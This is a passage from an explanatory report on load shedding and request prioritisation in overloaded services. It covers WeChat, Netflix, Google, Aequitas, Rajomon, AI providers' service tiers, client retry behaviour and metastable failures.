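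The overloaded server sets the cut-off for which requests to accept. Its callers have this cut-off and hold back requests that fall outside it, so they do most of the rejecting.

*HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a load spike of less than 10 minutes at Microsoft's search engine Bing, in a service that ran AI models for several other services. The service reduced its own work and stayed available, but its callers had no coordinated way to reduce their requests, so delays and errors spread to them. The share of repeated queries that got identical responses fell from about 90% to 63% and took over four hours to recover.

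DAGOR still wastes some work when a task needs two different overloaded services. If the second has a stricter cut-off, the first may do work for a task that the second then rejects. Zhou and colleagues note that at WeChat the first service is usually more heavily overloaded and so has the stricter cut-off.

### What the WeChat tests measured

Zhou and colleagues tested DAGOR on the simulated encryption service described earlier. Three more servers called that service, and 20 machines generated tasks with one to four calls. The system could resend a refused call up to three times. DAGOR's advantage over CoDel and SEDA was about 50% for tasks with two calls and grew for tasks with three and four. Its success rate stayed close to the theoretical maximum, the rate the system would reach if it wasted no capacity.

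Another test mixed tasks with one, two, three and four calls in equal proportions. Under CoDel, tasks with one call succeeded more often than the others, while under DAGOR all four kinds succeeded at about the same rate.

But these tests show little about how well the business priorities protect important requests. Every request had the same business priority in the comparison of success rates, and the priorities were random in the mixed test. The results therefore show the benefit of accepting or refusing whole tasks, but not how many payments succeed when servers are refusing messages. The evidence for the business priorities comes from WeChat's use of DAGOR for more than five years, including Lunar New Year peaks of around ten times the average daily load, but Zhou and colleagues give no success rates by type of request for those peaks.

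Uber adopted a similar scheme for Cinnamon, with 128 groups of users in each of its six tiers, as InfoQ (2024) reports. Cinnamon uses the labels on the last 1,000 requests to convert the share of requests it must refuse into a cut-off. In an example from Thomsen and colleagues, a service has received equal amounts of traffic in tiers 1 to 4 and must refuse 10%, so the cut-off is group 84 of tier 4. If the mix of traffic changes, the cut-off moves even when the share stays at 10%.

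### Netflix's gateway scores

Netflix introduced priorities in 2020 at Zuul, the gateway for requests from viewers' devices. Analytics India Magazine's *The Tech Behind Netflix’s Progressive Load Shedding* describes three groups of requests:

- Non-critical requests, such as logs and background traffic, do not affect playback but make up much of the load.
- Degraded-experience requests support features such as language selection and viewing history. Viewers notice when these fail, but can still watch.
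- Critical requests are necessary for playback. If one fails, the viewer presses play and gets an error message.

Zuul then gives each request a score from 1 to 100, with low numbers for the most important. Better Stack's *How Netflix Uses Throttling to Prevent 4 Big Streaming Problems* lists four criteria: what would stop working, whether a person or an automatic job made the request, whether there is a reasonable fallback, and how many requests of that kind the service receives. The last criterion concerns load rather than harm, since refusing a very common kind of request relieves more load. The score therefore combines the harm a refusal would do with the load it would relieve.

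Zuul refuses requests whose score is above a cut-off. The cut-off follows a cubic curve, which drops slowly at first and then steeply. At 35% overload it is still in the mid-90s, so Zuul refuses only the least important requests. A formula of this kind appears in Quarkus' *Load shedding reference guide*, which documents an experimental open-source tool for Java services:

cut-off = (1 − overload³) × number of priority groups

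Here overload runs from 0 to 1. With 100 groups, the cut-off is 96 at an overload of 0.35, which matches the figure for Netflix. It falls to 88 at 0.5, 49 at 0.8 and 27 at 0.9. The slides in *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts* (Lynch, 2025) show requests with scores of 2, 9, 24 and 99. On this curve, the gateway would start refusing the request scored 99 at an overload of about 0.22 and the one scored 24 at about 0.91.

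Quarkus sorts requests into 640 groups, one for each combination of five priorities and 128 groups of users. It never refuses health checks, the automatic requests that test whether a server is working. If an overloaded server refused them, the software that manages the servers might restart it or move its load to others. The guide advises developers to exempt other requests only if they are part of running the system and take less than a millisecond. If many requests were exempt, they could overload the server by themselves.

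In 2019, an outage left many Netflix viewers unable to play anything for a few hours. TechSpot's *Netflix explains how "Zuul" keeps streams uninterrupted while self-healing the servers* reports that a similar failure occurred in 2020, only days after Netflix began using the new filter. This time Zuul refused traffic until the service recovered, and Netflix's engineers reported no effect on members' ability to play. This is the result the design should produce, though the two outages may have differed in ways Netflix's comparison doesn't capture.

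### Priorities inside one Netflix service

The gateway had two weaknesses. It estimated the health of the services behind it partly from their error rates, which rise only after something has gone wrong. It also did not receive requests between internal services. Mendiratta and Fedorka note that many of Netflix's low-priority requests come from internal batch jobs.

Netflix added priorities inside individual services. *Enhancing Netflix Reliability with Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding* (Mendiratta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the change at PlayAPI, the service that devices call before they can start a video. When a viewer presses play, the device sends PlayAPI a user-initiated request. While the viewer is still browsing, the device sends prefetch requests for titles the viewer might choose, so that playback can start faster. If a prefetch fails, the only effect is a slightly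 longer wait after the viewer presses play. About half of all playback requests are prefetches.

PlayAPI limits the number of requests in progress. When it reached the limit, it used to refuse user-initiated and prefetch requests equally. Netflix then split the limit into two partitions, with 100% guaranteed to user-initiated requests and 0% to prefetch requests. Prefetch requests can use any free slots until user-initiated requests need them. The split has no effect while the server is below its limit.

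Separate servers for prefetch and playback requests would also have kept prefetching from disrupting playback. But they would have cost more, and playback could not easily have used the prefetch servers during a surge.

To test the new limiter, Netflix added a two-second delay to prefetch calls, 99% of which normally finish in under 0.2 seconds. By Little's law, calls that take ten times as long occupy ten times as many slots at the same traffic. On a server with the old limiter, prefetch and user-initiated requests both failed more often, and to the same extent. With the new limiter, all user-initiated requests succeeded.

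In a real incident a few months later, Android devices sent prefetch requests at 12 times the usual rate after engineers fixed an outage in Netflix's infrastructure, probably because the devices had queued them during the outage. PlayAPI lacked the capacity for this and at one point refused more than half of all requests. The success rate of prefetch requests fell as low as 20%, but for user-initiated requests it stayed above 99.4%. If PlayAPI had refused both kinds at the same rate, more than half of the attempts to start a video at that point would have failed, at least on the first try.

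This is better evidence than the WeChat tests that prioritisation protects important requests, because it gives separate success rates for the two kinds of traffic in a real overload. But the conditions were favourable, since the surge consisted of low-priority requests and refusing them removed it.

Netflix also had a surge of critical requests during a popular live event, and PlayAPI couldn't serve them all even after giving them capacity from the lower levels. Critical requests still succeeded more often than those in the next level, which succeeded more often than those in the level below. When most of the demand has the highest label, labels can do no more than preserve this order.

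### How other Netflix services use priorities

Netflix has since built a general tool for its other services. Each service measures its load, and a function for each priority level converts that load into the probability of refusing a request. The probability for one level reaches 100% before the service starts refusing requests at the next level up. The service therefore refuses requests in the same strict order as Google's quota rule, but the share it refuses changes gradually with load.

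In one set of experiments, Netflix prevented a service from adding servers, which it would normally do when processor use passed 45%. The service started refusing non-critical requests at 60% processor use and critical ones at 80%. The engineers raised traffic to more than six times the level at which the service would normally add servers. The rate of successful requests remained stable, and 99% of responses still arrived within a reasonable time.

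Both thresholds are above 45% so that, in normal operation, refusals do not stop the service from adding servers.

Some services run short of storage capacity rather than processor capacity. A Netflix service stores video files and sends them to the company's delivery network. It does not refuse writes, because new files must never be lost. It starts refusing less important reads when more than 40% of requests to the underlying database take longer than their target time. In a test with over 50 gigabits of reads a second, it refused only less important reads, whereas important reads and writes had also failed before this rule was added. Processor use stayed below 10%, so a rule based on it would not have refused anything.

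### What strict priority does to the lowest class

Under strict priority, the lowest class gets only the capacity that the others leave, so small changes in the other classes' traffic can have a large effect on it. If the four levels from the earlier example had a capacity of 1,300 units, the upper three would need 1,200. That would leave 100 for the 300 units of SHEDDABLE work, so a third of it would succeed. A 5% rise in traffic in the upper three levels would leave only 40 units for the lowest level, and a 10% rise would leave none.

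Such a loss of all service is called starvation. WeChat changes user priorities every hour, but this does not prevent starvation, because it only affects which users get through at the business priority where the cut-off falls. The system rejects every request below that business priority, whatever the user's priority.

A service can prevent starvation by reserving some capacity for less critical requests. For instance, if Netflix set PlayAPI's partitions to 90% and 10%, prefetching would keep a tenth of the slots even during a surge. Some critical requests that could otherwise have succeeded might then fail.

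Lavi, Tavori and colleagues (2026) say in *Prioritizing Microservice Requests via Retries* that priority queues, which start the most important waiting requests first, can starve low-priority work even when there is no overload. They propose a softer kind of priority that allows important requests more attempts. If a server refuses each attempt with probability *r*, a request allowed up to *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − *r*^*n*. Under overload, *r* settles at the value where the rate of successful requests equals the server's capacity.

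Suppose 100 important and 100 unimportant requests arrive each second at a server that can handle 100. Strict priority would serve all the important requests and none of the others. If the server instead rejects attempts from both classes at the same rate *r*, but allows important requests three attempts and unimportant ones only one, *r* is about 0.68. About 68% of the important requests and 32% of the unimportant ones then succeed. The server also receives about 315 attempts a second and uses some of its capacity to reject most of them.

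Starvation does more harm the longer it lasts. Google sets its default criticality for batch jobs on the assumption that they can retry minutes or hours later, and Netflix can usually add servers within a few minutes. An emergency cut to AI inference might last for days. A payroll run that could safely wait overnight would then be late, and its original label would understate the harm of refusing it.

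## Who sets the label and what keeps it truthful

Criticality labels protect important requests only if they are accurate. But the people who set them want their own requests to succeed, and they often face no penalty for marking those requests as highly critical.

The service in the earlier example had 800 units of capacity and 1,500 units of demand. With accurate labels, it served everything in the top two levels and a third of the 600 SHEDDABLE_PLUS units. If the teams behind half of that SHEDDABLE_PLUS work relabel it CRITICAL, the service has 700 units of capacity left for 800 units of CRITICAL demand. The relabelled work then succeeds 87.5% of the time instead of 33%. The SHEDDABLE_PLUS work that kept its label is all refused, and one in eight of the requests that really were CRITICAL now fails. If every team claims the highest label, the service again refuses requests at random.

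Google found this label inflation in its own data centres. *Aequitas* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studied the classes that network switches use to decide which data to forward first. Google's developers sort requests between servers into performance-critical, non-critical and best-effort, and the network has matching high, middle and low classes. More than half of the best-effort requests travelled in a higher class than they needed, while 17% of the performance-critical ones were not in the highest. *Aequitas* describes a "race to the top" in which developers often got a higher class for an application after an overload had slowed it too much, so more and more traffic moved up.

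*Learnings from Deploying Network QoS Alignment to Application Priorities for Storage Services* (Buckley, Pazhooheshy et al., 2025) describes one large user of Google's Spanner database that sent more than 99% of its traffic in the highest class, although about 90% was non-critical or best-effort. Not all mislabelling is an attempt to gain priority. Another large user sent everything in the middle class and acknowledged that it had chosen that class by trial and error.

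### Defaults and central assignment

The simplest remedy is to stop callers from choosing the label, as WeChat does with its central table of actions and Netflix does at its gateway. This works if whoever sets the label knows what each request is for. A company that wrote all the software can tell from the operation, because logging in and paying are different operations. An AI provider's customers write their own software, and they can send a medical question and a request for an advertising slogan through the same operation.

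Even within one company, central assignment can take years to introduce. Google's network now applies a fixed rule to many storage requests that puts performance-critical requests in the high class, non-critical ones in the middle and best-effort ones in the low class, whatever class the caller asked for. Buckley and colleagues report that the hardest part by far was convincing teams to accept a lower class for some of their requests. The engineers often started by applying the rule to a random half of one user's requests, to compare the two halves. After several years, about 72% of Spanner's requests were in the right class. The rule did not yet cover some users who had worked out their own complex policies with other teams at Google.

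The teams' fears were sometimes misplaced. In one cluster, the middle class carried nearly 11 times as much traffic as the low class but had only four times its guaranteed capacity. When the engineers moved one user's best-effort requests down to the less heavily loaded low class, the longest network delays for those requests became shorter.

The rule also leaves a gap, because it derives the network class from the priority that the application gives, and a team that wants better treatment can raise that priority instead. In the most extreme case, one user's performance-critical traffic grew fivefold while Google was introducing the rule. Buckley and colleagues don't explain the growth, which may have been genuine.

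### Quotas for each class

A quota limits how much traffic each caller may send with a high label. A caller that can label only 100 requests a second as critical has a reason to choose them carefully. For traffic between data centres, Google's BwE system similarly allocates bandwidth to each application by priority. When usage exceeds capacity, traffic may have to move to a lower priority, but Buckley and colleagues note that this downgrading does not account for the application's own needs.

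To set a quota on critical requests, someone has to judge how much important traffic each caller has. If a caller sends 100 critical requests a second and its quota is 300, it can label 200 less important ones as critical without penalty. A quota that is too small does the most harm in an emergency. An ambulance service whose quota suits an ordinary day would exceed it during a disaster. Callers can also get around per-account quotas by opening several accounts, unless the provider checks who is behind them.

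### Labels from a verified identity

Another option is to derive the label from the caller's verified identity. Red Hat's *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* describes a gateway for AI models that writes the priority header itself after checking the caller's credentials. If the caller is a program with its own account, the gateway sets the header to the program's administrative group. It uses "authenticated" for a person who has signed in and "unauthenticated" for anyone else.

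An administrator then assigns a priority to each of these names. In Red Hat's example, interactive applications get 100, ordinary requests get the default of 0, and batch work gets −10. The queue sends higher-priority requests to the models first.

The header comes from an open standard in which the calling client sets it instead, according to Gateway API Inference Extension's *Inference Objective*. Default values apply if the client doesn't set it. A client that knew the name of the highest level could therefore claim that level for every request, unless something in front of the models prevented this. The standard is still in alpha, and Red Hat advises against using its own version in production.

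Verifying callers' identities stops them from claiming someone else's priority, but it doesn't show what each request is for. If a hospital used one account for triage and for billing letters, both would get the same priority. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in networks, where operators commonly put all of an application's traffic in one class, so a critical application's background traffic is also treated as critical. In the three storage systems that Buckley and colleagues examined, most jobs used only one priority, but the few that used two or three accounted for most of the traffic. One label per caller would therefore suit most callers but could mislabel much of the traffic.

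Identity is also less informative when a reseller sends its customers' requests under its own account, because the provider can then identify only the reseller. A government register of essential users would have the same two weaknesses.

### Aequitas: downgrading the excess

Aequitas, the system that Zhang and colleagues designed, lets callers ask for any class but limits how much traffic enters the upper two. It relies on weighted fair queueing, in which each class has its own queue and the switch divides a full link among the queues by weight:

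guaranteed share of a class = its weight / sum of all weights

With weights of 8, 4 and 1, the high class gets at least 8/13 of the link, or about 62%. Any class can also use capacity that the others leave free. The high class is fast only while it carries fairly little traffic. With two classes weighted 4 and 1, each with more traffic than its guaranteed share, the high class becomes slower than the low one once it carries more than 80% of the traffic.

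Aequitas runs on the machines that send the requests:

1. Each machine keeps an admission probability for every destination and upper class, which starts at 1.
2. When an application asks for an upper class, the machine grants it with that probability. Otherwise it sends the request in the lowest class and tells the application.
3. If a request in an upper class arrives within the target time, the machine raises the probability by 0.01, but no more than once in a set interval.
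4. If the request is late, the machine lowers the probability by 0.01 for each packet of data in the request. It stops at a floor above zero, because it needs some requests in the class to measure the delay.

A sender with more traffic in a class has more late requests there, so its probability of getting that class falls further. In one simulation, two senders shared a link that could carry about 40 gigabits a second of high-class traffic within the target time. One sender requested the high class for 40 gigabits a second and the other for 80. Each got it for about 20, which was half of the first sender's traffic and a quarter of the second's. When the first sender requested it for only 10, it got nearly all of that, and the second used the remaining capacity.

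This gives senders a reason to label accurately. Suppose only 20 of the second sender's 80 gigabits are important. If it requests the high class for all 80, a random quarter gets in, including only 5 of the important 20. If it requests the high class for only the important 20, nearly all of them get in.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 33 machines and varied the share of traffic marked for the high class from 25% to 60%. The share admitted to that class stayed between 23% and 26%. When 60% was marked for it, Aequitas cut the 99.9th-percentile delay in the high class from 83 to 16 microseconds, close to the target of 15. The delay in the lowest class also fell, from 543 to 236 microseconds, even though that class received all the excess traffic, because requests in the upper classes finished sooner and fewer of them were competing for the link. On 20 real machines, the high class's share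 of traffic fell from 50% to 22%, against a target of 20%.

The evidence from Google's live network is weaker because the production results in both papers come from the fixed rule described above, without the automatic downgrading. The method also needs senders to run Google's software honestly. An AI provider could not expect that of its customers, though it might run something similar at its own gateway.

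Aequitas picks at random which requests to downgrade and has no information about why a caller's high-class traffic has grown, so a hospital with a genuine surge would lose as much priority as a company that had labelled everything critical. Zhang and colleagues also point out that Aequitas doesn't guarantee any application a fixed amount of traffic, so each one's share shrinks as others join.

### Rajomon: paying with tokens

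*Rajomon* (Xing, Giannoukos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market in which each client receives tokens at a set rate and attaches some to every request. Each service sets a price in tokens for each kind of request and refuses requests that carry too few.

In their example, a client with 10 tokens wants to log in, and the login service's price is 5. The client attaches 5 tokens, and the login service accepts the request. It then calls an authentication service and a home-page service, attaching 5 tokens to each call. Both are overloaded and have raised their prices, to 8 and 7, so they refuse the calls. The login service raises its own price to reflect the higher of the two, and clients hold back requests that don't have enough tokens to meet it. Since every call carries the same number of tokens as the original request, overloaded services tend to refuse calls from the same tasks, as they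 do under DAGOR.

A service raises its price by roughly 3 to 13 tokens for each millisecond that its queueing delay exceeds a threshold. When the delay is less than half the threshold, the price falls by one token at a time. A request's total price is the service's own price plus the highest price among the services it calls. To save work, a service reports its prices in only some of its responses, for instance one in five.

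Xing and colleagues tested Rajomon on a demonstration hotel-booking system and raised demand from 4,000 to 10,000 requests a second. Rajomon's goodput reached 5,000 a second within about two seconds. DAGOR also answered about 5,000 a second, but mostly too late, and TopFull left the service unavailable for four seconds. When clients sent several kinds of request at once, Rajomon's goodput was 45% to 245% higher than that of the other systems. However, the group had written its own versions of those systems, and the overload of only 10 seconds put TopFull at a disadvantage because it adjusts slowly.

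A token budget could also encourage callers to label requests truthfully. A caller with 1,000 tokens and 200 requests each second can attach 5 tokens to each request. If the price rises to 20 tokens, its budget covers only 50 requests, so it has a reason to pick the most important ones. Rajomon's clients instead attach a random number of tokens to each request, so that refusals increase smoothly as prices rise. Its tests therefore show how well prices control overload, but not whether they lead callers to reveal which requests matter.

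Someone also has to decide how many tokens each caller receives, which largely determines whose requests get through. Because the client's own software creates the tokens, a dishonest client could give itself more. Xing and colleagues assume clients are trustworthy, and note that a server would otherwise have to check how many tokens they use.

### Service tiers at AI providers

AI providers charge for priority in real money, which customers can't create for themselves. The customer usually chooses a service tier by setting a field in each request. Each tier has its own price, speed and risk of refusal. Most prices are per token, which here means a word or part of a word, not the kind of token Rajomon uses.

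OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens at Standard, the middle tier, $25 at Flex and $100 at Fast. Flex is slower than Standard, and OpenAI may refuse a Flex request when capacity is short. The customer then pays nothing and can retry at Standard. Fast, which OpenAI called Priority until 30 July 2026, is up to 2.5 times as fast as Standard.

OpenAI may move some Fast requests down to Standard, at the Standard price, but only when Fast is running poorly and the customer's traffic is also rising too quickly, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*. As a rule of thumb, *Fast mode* advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. An emergency service that suddenly needed far more capacity could easily exceed that rate.

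OpenAI's tiers also change often. OpenAI's *Flagship models* announces that new models will not have the Flex tier, which the company will retire. OpenAI has also added an Ultrafast tier, which for the GPT-6.2 models costs three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. A government order that named a tier could soon be out of date.

Google's tiers for its Gemini models resemble its internal labels. Loher and Harrirou (2026), in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, write that Flex customers pay half price by "downgrading criticality" of their requests. Google calls Flex traffic "sheddable" and Priority traffic "non-sheddable". Priority combines a price with two of the other remedies. Each customer has a Priority quota, by default 0.3 times the Standard limit, and Google moves any excess traffic down to Standard.

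Anthropic now describes its tiers as legacy. Its *Service tiers* limits Priority to organisations that already have a capacity commitment. They get it in exchange for committed spending, according to its *Rate limits*. Everyone else has Standard, which doesn't guarantee availability. Chacko's *Enum Class AnthropicServiceTier* documents a setting that uses priority capacity if there is any and Standard otherwise.

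Amazon sells access to several companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* lists Priority, Standard and Flex tiers, and a Reserved tier in which customers pay a fixed price for a set capacity. The table's Bedrock percentages come from Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a study guide.

| Tier | Price relative to Standard | Treatment when capacity is short | Reason for a move down to Standard |
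|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Fast | 2 times | Faster processing | Traffic growing too quickly while Fast is running poorly |
| OpenAI Flex | Half | Slower, possible refusal | Does not apply |
| Google Priority | 1.75 to 2 times | Ahead of Standard and Flex | Traffic above the Priority limit |
| Google Flex | Half | Delay of minutes, possible refusal or eviction | Does not apply |
| Anthropic Priority | Committed spending | Ahead of all other requests | No priority capacity available |
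| Amazon Reserved | Fixed price for reserved capacity | Separate, prioritised capacity | Traffic above the reserved amount |
| Amazon Priority | 1.75 times | Ahead of Standard and Flex | None listed |
| Amazon Flex | Half | After Standard | Does not apply |

All four companies also sell batch processing at half the Standard price, although AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* offers it only for some models. The customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. At Google, the results can take up to 24 hours.

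### What the price reveals

A price discourages customers from claiming a high tier for everything, but it doesn't prevent them. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-6 Astra costs 5 cents at Standard and 10 cents at Fast, excluding input. A company that earns a few dollars from each conversation may pay the extra 5 cents every time. OpenAI also lets customers make Fast the default for a whole project, so every request gets the label without anyone having judged it. OpenAI advises against running large batch jobs in Fast mode but does not forbid it.

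The low tiers are somewhat more informative. A customer who chooses Flex has accepted that the work may be late or fail, which is fair evidence that it can wait for some minutes. The choice doesn't show that the work is unimportant or could wait for days. For example, Google recommends Flex for academic research on a limited budget and for content moderation that can tolerate a short delay.

A request's tier doesn't show whether the work is autonomous either. Google recommends Flex for agents that run in the background, and OpenAI recommends Ultrafast for coding, where a model may take many steps by itself.

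If a government ordered providers to refuse Flex requests, some of the work would still run, but at the Standard tier and twice the price. Google's sample code tries Flex three times, waiting 15 seconds in all, and then sends the request at Standard.

A service tier shows how much a customer will pay for speed and reliability, not how much the public depends on the answer. An ambulance dispatcher on a tight budget might use Standard while an advertising agency pays for Priority. When capacity runs short, the provider would serve the agency first, and an order that spared only the highest tier would cut off the dispatcher.

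## Client backoff and retries

Refusing a request relieves a server only if the client then backs off. Many programs treat a refusal as a brief fault and automatically retry, as Google's sample code for Flex does. Retrying makes sense when one server among many has a problem, but when the whole service is overloaded, retries add to the overload.

### How retries multiply

Suppose a server refuses each attempt with probability *r* and a client makes up to three attempts. Every request produces a first attempt, a share *r* of them produce a second, and a share *r*² a third:

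attempts per request = 1 + *r* + *r*²

If clients try each request at most three times and the server refuses 10% of attempts, each request produces 1.11 attempts on average. The average rises to 1.75 when the server refuses 50% and 2.71 when it refuses 90%, and it approaches 3 as the refusal rate nears 100%.

Extra attempts reduce the number of requests an overloaded server answers, because refusing them takes work. If refusals took no work, the extra attempts would change only which requests got through. For example, if a server can answer 800 requests a second but receives 1,000, and a refusal takes a tenth of the work of an answer, it answers 778 a second without retries. If clients make up to three attempts per request, about 2,200 attempts arrive each second and the server answers only 643 requests.

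Retries after a timeout do more damage than retries after a refusal. The server may still be working on the first attempt when the second arrives, even though, as Yanacek notes, the client has often stopped waiting for the first answer. One remedy he describes is for clients to include their timeout in each request, so the server can drop requests it cannot answer in time.

In a chain of services, retries multiply at every layer. Suppose the server that builds a web page calls service A, which calls service B, which calls an overloaded database. If each of the three callers makes three attempts, one page load can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts on the database. With five callers in the chain, it could produce 243.

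### Google's limits on retries

When only a few servers in a data centre are overloaded, Google wants its clients to retry, and to do so immediately. The retry will probably reach a different server. If 5% of the servers refuse everything, all three attempts fail for only about one request in 8,000. When most of the servers are overloaded, a retry is useless and the error should go back to the user. A single client can't easily tell which situation it is in, so Google combines several rules:

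- A client makes at most three attempts per request. If three attempts have all reached overloaded servers, the whole data centre is probably overloaded.
- Each client has a retry budget. It tracks what share of its requests are retries, and retries only while that share is below 10%.
- Only the layer directly above the server that refused may retry.
- A server that judges the overload to be widespread answers "overloaded; don't retry" instead of sending its usual refusal.

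The budget has almost no effect when few servers are refusing requests. With 5% of the servers refusing, 100 requests lead to about 5 retries, which is within the budget. With half of them refusing, 100 requests would lead to 75 retries, but the budget allows only about 10. In the worst case, when the data centre refuses nearly everything, the limit of three attempts alone would let traffic grow to almost 3 times its normal level, while the budget holds it to 1.1 times. For the example server with a capacity of 800, a budget of this size would raise the number of requests answered per second from 643 to 767.

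Each request carries a count of how many times the client has already tried it, and servers use these counts to judge how widespread an overload is. If many recent requests are second or third attempts, other servers are probably refusing requests too.

In the chain with the overloaded database, service B would try the database up to three times and then return "overloaded; don't retry" to A, or a poorer answer if it could produce one without the database. Neither A nor the page server would retry, so the database would receive 3 attempts instead of 27.

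Like Aequitas, these rules depend on clients that follow them, and an AI provider can't count on that from its customers.

### Adaptive throttling

A budget limits retries, but a client's new requests can also overload the server. Google's clients therefore use a method Google calls adaptive throttling, in which a client that has had many requests refused drops some new ones without sending them. The constant *K* in the formula given earlier sets how many it drops.

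Suppose the application attempted 1,000 requests in the last two minutes, the server accepted 300, and *K* is 2. The client drops each new request with probability (1,000 − 2 × 300) / 1,001, or about 0.40. It sends about 600 requests, of which the server accepts 300 and refuses 300.

The request count includes requests that the client dropped. If the application responds to failures by trying twice as often, the count rises to 2,000 and the probability of dropping a request rises to about 0.70, so the client still sends about 600 to the server. However often the application retries, its traffic to the server stays near *K* times what the server accepts.

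With *K* = 1.1, the client would send only 330 requests and the server would have to refuse 30. However, a lower *K* slows recovery. Suppose the server suddenly becomes able to accept everything while the application keeps attempting 1,000 requests every two minutes. By the formula, a client with *K* = 2 stops holding requests back after about 50 seconds, and one with *K* = 1.1 after about 12 minutes. Google therefore uses the lower values only for services where refusing a request takes nearly as much work as answering it.

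### Backoff and jitter

With exponential backoff, a client waits before retrying and lengthens the wait after each refusal, usually by doubling it. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*, a guide for users of its AI models, gives waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds as an example. Jitter is a random change to each wait, which stops clients that failed together from retrying at the same time.

Suppose a server that can handle 100 requests a second refuses 1,000 clients at once. If they all wait exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds before successive retries, they return in four bursts. The server accepts 100 requests from each burst and refuses the rest, so after 15 seconds only 400 clients have succeeded, although the server could have handled 1,500 requests in that time.

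If each client instead waits a random time between zero and the same limits, the first round of retries is spread over about 1 second, and roughly 100 succeed. The second round is spread over 2 seconds, and about 200 succeed. The third is spread over 4 seconds, and about 400 succeed. The last 300 clients retry over 8 seconds, at fewer than 40 a second, and all of them succeed.

Backoff with jitter works well after a short surge. If new requests keep arriving faster than the server can complete them, waiting only postpones the retries, so clients also need to limit how many times they retry.

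### When overload outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, call this a metastable failure and describe three states. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system copes with its normal load but might not recover from a temporary overload. In the metastable state, overload persists and the system completes very little useful work. They argue that the root cause is the feedback loop that sustains the failure, not the event that triggered it (quoted in Brooker, 2021).

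*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to show how retries can keep a server overloaded after a surge ends. The server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any unanswered request every four steps until they get a response. The server recovers from a short surge, but after a longer one its backlog keeps growing even though clients are again making only 30 new requests per step.

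The server needs four steps to work through a queue of 140 requests. Once the queue is longer than that, clients resend every request at least once before the answer arrives. The server then receives 60 or more requests a step, the queue grows, and clients resend each request even more times. The server is as busy as ever, but much of its work is answering requests it has already answered. If demand rose to 70 requests a step for two steps, it would leave a queue of 70, which the server would clear at 5 a step. If demand stayed at 70 for five steps, it would leave a queue of 175, and the system wouldn't recover.

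A 10% retry budget would help by capping the load at 33 requests a step, just under the server's capacity. Limiting clients to one retry per request would not, because 60 requests a step would still arrive. Even the 10% budget would fail if normal demand were 33, because it would allow 36 requests a step and the backlog would never clear. A service that normally runs within about 9% of its capacity can't rely on a 10% budget to prevent this kind of failure.

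In the model, exponential backoff also removes the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer that the server answer original requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting that backoff adds. Google's servers treat retries and original requests alike, so that a request refused by one busy server can quickly succeed at another. The advice differs partly because the model has only one server and an unlimited queue.

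Operators run services in the vulnerable state because it is far more efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that appeared to be metastable. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. Engineers used load shedding to end more than 55% of them. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. The public reports often lacked detail, so some classifications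 are judgement calls. Minor incidents rarely lead to a public report.

Metastable failures are hard to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict the conditions under which a service is vulnerable to them.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a software fault crashed Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to Google Cloud's services are authorised and within quota. The fault had been in production for two weeks without causing trouble, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025).

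In its report on the outage, which its customer Ventrata copied to a public status page, Google explains why recovery was slower in some large regions. As Service Control's programs restarted, they all accessed the same database table at once and overloaded the systems behind it. Google calls this a "herd effect" and acknowledges that Service Control lacked the randomised exponential backoff that would have prevented it. Engineers limited how fast the programs could restart and moved some traffic to other databases. In us-central1, recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

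The engineers intervened, so it is unclear whether this overload would have continued indefinitely. The company publishes detailed advice on retries, yet it left backoff out of one of its most important systems. The omission probably went unnoticed because it mattered only when many programs restarted together.

The AWS outage of October 2025 is a clearer case of a metastable failure. Retries kept the system that managed AWS's machines overloaded for about three hours after engineers had fixed the original fault. The limits AWS placed on requests lasted much longer than the overload. AWS began to relax them at 11:23 a.m. and restored normal operation at 1:50 p.m. It now plans to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue.

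### How AI clients retry

Retries worsened, or at least threatened to worsen, an overload at OpenAI on 10 February 2026. Demand for one of its models exceeded capacity, and paying ChatGPT users had failed conversations for about 105 minutes. OpenAI (2026) reports that its engineers switched on load shedding, added capacity, and disabled "certain retry behaviors" to prevent amplification.

Most developers use AI models through a library that retries automatically. Mintlify documents the default retry settings of OpenAI's Python library, and Google Cloud documents those of its own library. AWS describes the standard retry settings of its libraries, and Anthropic describes those of Claude Code, its coding agent.

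| Client | Attempts per request by default | Waiting between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python library | 3 | Exponential backoff with jitter |
| Google's Gen AI library | 5 | From 1 second, doubling to at most 60, with jitter |
| AWS's libraries | 3 | Exponential backoff with jitter |
| Claude Code | Up to 11 | Exponential backoff |

AWS's libraries also have a quota that stops retries when they keep failing, much like Google's internal retry budget. A limit on attempts per request is weaker, because if a provider refused every attempt, a program using Google's library with the default settings would eventually send five attempts for every request.

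A provider can tell clients how long to wait before retrying, but they may not follow the instruction. Anthropic's Python library, in the code reproduced by Supermodel Tools, follows it only if the wait is 60 seconds or less, and otherwise uses its own backoff schedule. During an emergency cut that lasted for hours, the provider would therefore need a way to stop retries altogether.

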